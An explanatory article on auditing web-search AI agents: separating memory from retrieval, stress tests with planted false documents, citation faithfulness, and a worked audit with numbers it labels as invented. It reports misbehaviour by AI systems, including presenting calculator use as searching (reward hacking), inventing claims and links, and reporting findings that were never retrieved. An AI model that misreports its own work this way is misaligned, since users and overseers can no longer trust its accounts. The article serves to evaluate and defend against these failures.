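Harder questions would also have lowered the scores, so Fan and colleagues had people who hadn't helped write the questions attempt both benchmarks. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the new questions aren't much harder for people. They could still be harder for agents, for example if the agents' search service covered obscure new pages poorly. The researchers used only one search service and list this as a limitation.

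The drops also don't closely match how much the models could answer from memory. MiniMax's closed-book score was about twice GLM 5.1's, so if lost memory fully explained the drops, we would expect MiniMax to fall much further, but it fell slightly less. This comparison is rough because a model may be able to answer some questions either from memory or by searching.

Rankings on older benchmarks still predict performance to a fair degree, though Fan and colleagues conclude that they no longer do so reliably. The rank correlation (1 would mean an identical order) is 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, and 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. The four closed models tested took the top four places on LiveBrowseComp and were all in the top five on BrowseComp.

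Memory can still help with part of a question, since only one clue has to be recent. One LiveBrowseComp question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026, then asks what year a similar flaw appeared in an email marketing tool. Once an agent has found the new flaw, it might remember the old one, from 2020. The benchmark largely rules out answering from memory alone, but a right answer doesn't prove that every part of it came from a web page.

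### Pages with altered facts

Another way to test whether answers follow the evidence is to make the evidence false rather than remove it. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote a new document for each query. This let them control whether each document was true, was relevant and looked trustworthy. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

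When every document was false, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and every system answered at least 10% correctly. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero. In tests without search, the models also did much better on HotpotQA than on BrowseComp-Plus, so their correct HotpotQA answers probably came mostly from memory. The models were right to disregard the false pages, but it would be wrong for a benchmark to count those answers as successful searches.

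Rousseau and colleagues hold that BrowseComp-Plus is too recent for current models to know the answers, but this is hard to reconcile with the scores of 20% to 44.5% that Fan and colleagues measured without tools. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that Rousseau and colleagues tested smaller models, namely small versions of GPT-5 and open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues also gave their larger models four attempts and encouraged them to guess.

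False documents led to more wrong answers than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, answered wrongly in 34% of its runs when every document was irrelevant and in 59% when every document was false. The false documents may have been easier to reject than real misinformation, since the people who checked a sample found some of the errors obvious to anyone who knew the topic.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested subtler falsehoods on questions that agents couldn't answer from memory. Its 100 tasks use invented business records, and an agent has to combine several of them to reach the answer. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and made all three of its March deliveries on time. The records point to Brindle Components. The altered version keeps every true record but adds a short trade article that names Orison Fabrication.

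That one document lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%. These models and a fourth strong one gave the planted answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved without the document. The agents often retrieved true records and still accepted the document. With a different harness, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 48 points instead of 66.

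The agents clearly based these answers on the evidence, but on the wrong piece of it. They seem to have found a direct statement of the answer more persuasive than records they would have had to combine. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with research agents that write long reports. Those agents could adopt false conclusions from planted documents, even though models asked separately to check the documents consistently classed them as misleading.

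Small edits to the evidence can also show whether an agent notices that a fact is missing. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example with two sentences, one saying that Mara Lin founded a museum and the other that she was born in Bellhaven. After the researchers deleted the birthplace, a comparison system still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the remaining sentence, which doesn't mention it. The paper's own system responded correctly to 92% of edits that only reworded the evidence, but to 69% of those that changed its meaning.

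Keeping a remembered answer when a page contradicts it helps an agent if the page is false and hurts if the memory is out of date. The agent's own queries may make outdated memories harder to correct, because searching for a suspected answer tends to return pages that mention it. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes earlier work in which models more often failed to accept a correction when their own wrong answer also appeared in the text. It also describes a study in which models considered whether recently changed facts had changed, but this reasoning was rarely reflected in their final answers.

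## How to check an agent's answer from its trace

Removing or altering evidence requires control over what an agent can find. Someone who has only a finished run can still learn a good deal by working out how the agent reached its answer, then making the easiest useful check.

| Route | What the trace supports | What it leaves open | Cheapest next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The agent looked nothing up | Whether the answer is right, and whether the model knew it or guessed | Ask whether the fact could have changed, then look it up independently |
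| Direct navigation | The agent chose an address without searching | Whether the page loaded and contains the answer | Open the recorded page and find the answer |
| Search | The agent sent a query and got results | Whether a result supports the answer, and whether the model already had it | Find the passage, then rerun the question with tools off |
| Failed run | The agent gave no usable answer | What it would have answered | Count it separately and read the last step |

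The checker should use the actions in the trace to determine whether the agent searched or answered from memory, because a summary field can be wrong. In the news experiment, for example, a faulty flag recorded a search by Gemini on every question.

### Checks for each route

When an agent answers directly, without searching, the trace contains no evidence for the answer, so the checker has to look elsewhere. The checker should first ask whether the fact could have changed since the model's training. The film that drew on the Dodecanese Campaign won't change, so any good reference work will do. An officeholder or a filing deadline can change, so the checker needs a source that is recent and preferably official.

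This lookup is still necessary when an agent sounds confident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 discussed a research project. The model gave accurate tables of results, but with equal confidence it misdescribed what one program did and wrote that the paper lacked a test it had. When the researcher challenged the inconsistencies, the model called its false claims "statements I invented to sound complete". This was only one session, and a model's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong too, but it shows why asking an agent whether it is sure is a poor check.

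**Direct navigation.** The checker should confirm that the page loaded, because an agent can request an address that doesn't work and answer anyway. Xu and colleagues tested six small open models and found that between 0% and 58% of attempts to open a page produced an address error, depending on the model and its settings. Their agents used a fixed collection of about 11 million pages, so a real address outside the collection may also have counted as an error.

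If the page did load, the checker should find the answer in its text and make sure the page is about the right person or event. The agent's own note about the page isn't enough, since the model wrote that note.

If the agent found its answer by searching, the checker should find and read the passage that supports it. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, automates part of this. Its evaluators receive every address the agent visited, download the pages and test whether the information in the agent's finished document could have come from them. When a task requires citations, they also check that the cited pages appear in the browsing history.

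This check can catch an agent that never opened a relevant page, but not one that opened the right page and answered from memory. Pages also change, so later checks are more reliable if the harness saves each page's text during the run.

Long runs are harder to check because the supporting passage could be on any of dozens of pages. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should therefore link each key claim to the specific evidence for it, not just log their actions.

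The checker can then rerun the question with tools off to test whether the model could have answered from memory. This should be done several times, since one attempt may be lucky, and with the rest of the prompt unchanged, since instructions about guessing can change how often a model declines. If the model gives the agent's answer every time, the search may only have confirmed it. If the model can't answer without tools, the page probably supplied the answer.

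A run that ends without an answer shouldn't count as a wrong answer from memory or from search. The last step in the trace may show whether the agent reached its step limit, hit a blocked page or produced a reply that the harness couldn't read. An auditor should report the failure rate next to the accuracy of the completed runs, because users care about both.

### An audit of 100 runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 factual questions and an auditor checks every answer against an up-to-date reference. The numbers in this example are invented.

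| Route | Runs | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| Direct navigation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Direct answer | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Failed | 10 | – | – | – |

The agent answered 90 questions and got 74 right, an accuracy of 82%. That figure understates the accuracy of searched answers and greatly overstates that of direct answers, which make up 22% of all answers but half of the errors. Counting failures as errors would lower accuracy to 74%, but would mix wrong answers with runs that misled nobody.

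Because of the selection effect, the table doesn't show that searching caused the lower error rate. To test this, the auditor would have to rerun the questions the agent answered directly and require it to search.

The auditor next looks for a supporting passage in each of the 60 searched runs and repeats those questions with tools off.

| | A retrieved passage supports the answer | No retrieved passage supports it |
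|---|---|---|
| Model gives the same answer with tools off | 27 | 9 |
| Model gives another answer or none | 21 | 3 |

The web probably supplied the answer in the 21 runs where a passage supports it and the model couldn't produce it without tools. In another 27, the user can verify the answer, but the model may have known it before searching. The 9 unsupported answers that the model repeats without tools probably came from memory. The last 3 could be guesses, inferences from several pages, or cases where the auditor missed a passage.

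Suppose that 45 of the 48 supported answers are right, compared with 9 of the 12 unsupported ones. The error rates are then about 6% and 25%, even though all 60 runs took the same route. In this example, the three supported answers that were wrong came from pages that were wrong or out of date.

Checking everything by hand becomes impractical for a log of thousands of runs. A single random sample would consist mostly of searched answers and say little about the other routes. The auditor should instead sample each route separately, then weight the results by how common each route is:

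$$\hat{a} = \sum_r \frac{N_r}{N}\,\hat{a}_r$$

Here $N_r$ is the number of answers that used route $r$, $N$ is the total number of answers and $\hat{a}_r$ is the accuracy of the sample from that route. Suppose the auditor checks ten answers from each route and finds 9 right for search, 8 for direct navigation and 6 for direct answers. Adding these up gives 23 out of 30, or 77%. Weighting each route's accuracy by its number of answers (60, 10 and 20) gives the correct estimate, 82%.

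Ten answers per route are too few for a useful error rate. If 6 of 10 direct answers are right, the exact 95% interval for their accuracy is 26% to 88%. With 100 answers per route, the margin for direct answers shrinks to about ten percentage points either way.

An auditor who mainly wants the overall accuracy can divide the checks in proportion to $N_r\sqrt{a_r(1-a_r)}$, which gives more checks to routes that are common or have accuracy close to 50%. With 300 checks and the rates above, that means checking about 170 searched answers, 38 answers from direct navigation and 92 direct answers. The auditor won't know the true rates in advance, so they have to be estimated from a small first sample.

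### Citations added after the answer

A model can write an answer first and then look for a page to cite, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization. A citation is correct if the page supports the claim, but it is faithful only if the answer depended on the page. A post-rationalized citation can therefore be correct and still mislead readers about where the answer came from.

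In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a citation could be moved to a different passage. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model five passages per question and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and ran the question again.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

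The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, three question sets that use Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which uses other web pages, it moved for only 2.9%.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1 and two other search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original model. The experiment could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is possible. The researchers turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same passages, so the comparison is fair but doesn't test how the agents normally gather evidence.

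A moved citation shows that the model chose which passage to cite partly by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have learned Ledger's name from the right passage and then cited the wrong one. The added words also made the plot summary state part of the claim, so citing it was careless but not completely arbitrary.

When the researchers planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the altered passage appeared among the citations 79% to 90% of the time. In control runs without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. The 79% to 90% rate alone therefore doesn't show that post-rationalization is widespread, and a similar test would need control runs too.

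If a cited page supports the claim, a reader can use it to verify the answer even when the agent answered from memory and added the citation afterward. Finding out where the answer came from requires rerunning the agent with its tools off.

### Citations that don't support the claim

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published an early test of eight AI search tools, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave the tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

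*AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time. Government Technology gives error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and reports that ChatGPT Search was wrong on 134 of 200 queries. The tools rarely declined to answer, and some invented links.

Some of the publishers blocked AI crawlers, so a tool may not have been allowed to read the article. That excuses a failure to find it but not a confident wrong answer. Identifying an article from an excerpt is also an unusual task, so these rates don't show how often citations fail in answers to ordinary questions. Companies have also replaced the tools since then.

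Later tests looked at more typical answers. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. ASIS International reports sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in less than 25%. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that the cited sources didn't support one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. These tests measured different things, so the falling percentages aren't evidence of a trend.

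Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated three checks that a reader might otherwise run together. They had 14 models write research reports, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
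| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited pages support the claims, not how many claims are true. A true claim fails if the cited page doesn't mention it. Their program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the model may not have meant it to cover them all. Both choices make sense for testing citations, but they would make the scores misleadingly low as a measure of truth.

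Citations supported the agents' claims less often when the agents were allowed to do more research. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. A checker with limited time should therefore examine more citations in reports from long runs, even though those reports may look better researched.

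*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests financial research agents, found that readers couldn't verify 10% to 20% of claims from their citations. One report said that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a page that the benchmark's researchers couldn't find, even in a web archive. A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, so the checker has to look for another source before marking the answer wrong.

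*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tests separately whether cited pages exist and reports that 3% to 13% of the addresses are fabricated. It warns that benchmarks can overstate reliability if they assume that every cited page exists. For example, if 10% of addresses are fabricated and 90% of the other pages support their claims, a benchmark that scores only the pages it can open would report 90%, although only 81% of all citations support their claims.

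### Agents that report a search they didn't make

A browser action in a trace may not be a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how training scores a model instead of doing the intended task). An auditor who sorted runs by tool name would count these calculations as searches.

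OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes this behavior in its tests for deception, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". To predict how often a new model will behave in such ways, OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply and counts the problems.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared predictions from simulated deployment with what happened in ChatGPT. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the real product. A low rate in testing before release therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in use.

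One in 2,800 replies is still rare, but the count includes replies that involved no browsing, so the rate among replies that appear to include a search must be higher. A sample of 300 replies would contain about 0.1 cases on average, so a hand audit of that size would almost certainly miss the behavior. A program could find many cases by flagging browser queries that contain only arithmetic.

OpenAI's graders could also read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. An outside checker should compare the agent's account of its research with the recorded queries and results. Search-R1 reported findings that weren't in its search results, which this comparison would reveal. If a product doesn't provide a trace, the user can't make the comparison and should treat a statement such as "I checked several sources" as unverified.

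### Benchmark answers that are already online

An agent on the live web can also pass a search test by finding the test's own answers, since it can visit the quiz sites that TriviaQA's questions came from. If it searches for the exact wording of the Dodecanese question, it may find a quiz page that lists the question with its answer, *The Guns of Navarone*.

That run would pass the checks for a searched answer, because the page loaded, contained the answer and supported it. An ordinary user could use the quiz page as a source, though a fairly weak one, but the run is useless to a researcher measuring how well the agent finds and combines evidence.

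A researcher can check whether the agent retrieved a copy of the question by comparing the text of every retrieved page with it. A long run of identical words is a strong sign of a copy, as is an address from a quiz site or dataset host. The best next step is to block those pages and run the questions again. Discarding the affected runs instead could bias the result, because widely copied questions may also be easier.

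New questions avoid the problem only for a while. The answers to the recent questions in *LiveBrowseComp* could spread online in the same way once people discuss or copy them.

### When the answer key is wrong

Trivia answer keys can be out of date. A 2017 quiz question about the world's most populous country would have China as its answer, but India overtook China in 2023. An agent that searches and answers "India" is right, but a program that grades with the old key marks it wrong.

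Answer keys can also be incomplete. Bolivia and Paraguay are both landlocked countries in South America, so a question that asks for one has two valid answers. If the key lists only Paraguay, an agent that finds a good page about Bolivia and answers "Bolivia" loses the point.

An outdated answer key lowers the score for searched answers more than for remembered ones, because a model may remember the same old fact that the key contains. Suppose 4 answers out of 100 have changed since someone wrote the key. A model gives the old facts for all four from memory but finds the new ones when it searches. Searching raises its true accuracy on the 100 questions by four points, but its score against the key falls by four, so the measured effect of searching is eight points too low.

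If an answer key wrongly rejects three correct answers, those three make up 6% of the apparent errors for a system with 50 answers marked wrong, but 30% for a system with 10.

Faulty answer keys can also affect the hallucination rates that companies publish. OpenAI tested its ChatGPT agent on SimpleQA, about four thousand short factual questions, and reported a hallucination rate based on incorrect answers. If an answer key in such a test were out of date, a correct answer from a current web page would count as a hallucination.

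A person should therefore review answers that a program marks wrong, with the retrieved page available but without knowing whether the agent answered from search or from memory. The reviewer should also check some answers marked right. Otherwise the review can only raise scores, and it will miss outdated answers that match an outdated key.

### Requiring a search every time

Requiring a search for every question would give the checker at least one query and some results to inspect, and it would help with facts that have changed. But a search takes time and money, and it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. This may have happened with 33 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers in Kale's test.

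The time and money an agent uses depend heavily on what it does after its first search. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B with thinking on took an average of 23 seconds and cost about two cents per question. Qwen3-8B with thinking off took 140 seconds and cost $2.52, because it took an average of 113 turns. These questions required long answers, so a simple trivia lookup should be cheaper. A developer who requires searches should still limit how many an agent can make.

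Requiring an agent to search also doesn't ensure that its answer comes from the web. Xu and colleagues credited a run's score to the model's memory if the run retrieved none of the pages they had listed as relevant. By this measure, some models got more than half of their completeness score from memory. The list may have missed some useful pages, so the true share could be lower.

In the invented audit, suppose the auditor reruns the 20 direct answers with a required search. Searching corrects 6 of the 8 wrong answers but makes 1 of the 12 right ones wrong, which leaves 17 right. Overall accuracy rises from 82% to 88%. That is a good gain from 20 extra searches, but it depends on so many of the direct answers being wrong. If 19 of the 20 had been right from memory, searching could have corrected at most one.

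A developer could avoid some of the harm by having the model answer from memory first, then search and keep both answers. In this example, the answers would differ on the six questions that searching corrected and the one it made wrong. A person who chose correctly between the two answers in those seven cases would have 18 right answers out of 20. The method would miss any error that the model repeated after searching, so facts that are likely to have changed would still need an independent check.
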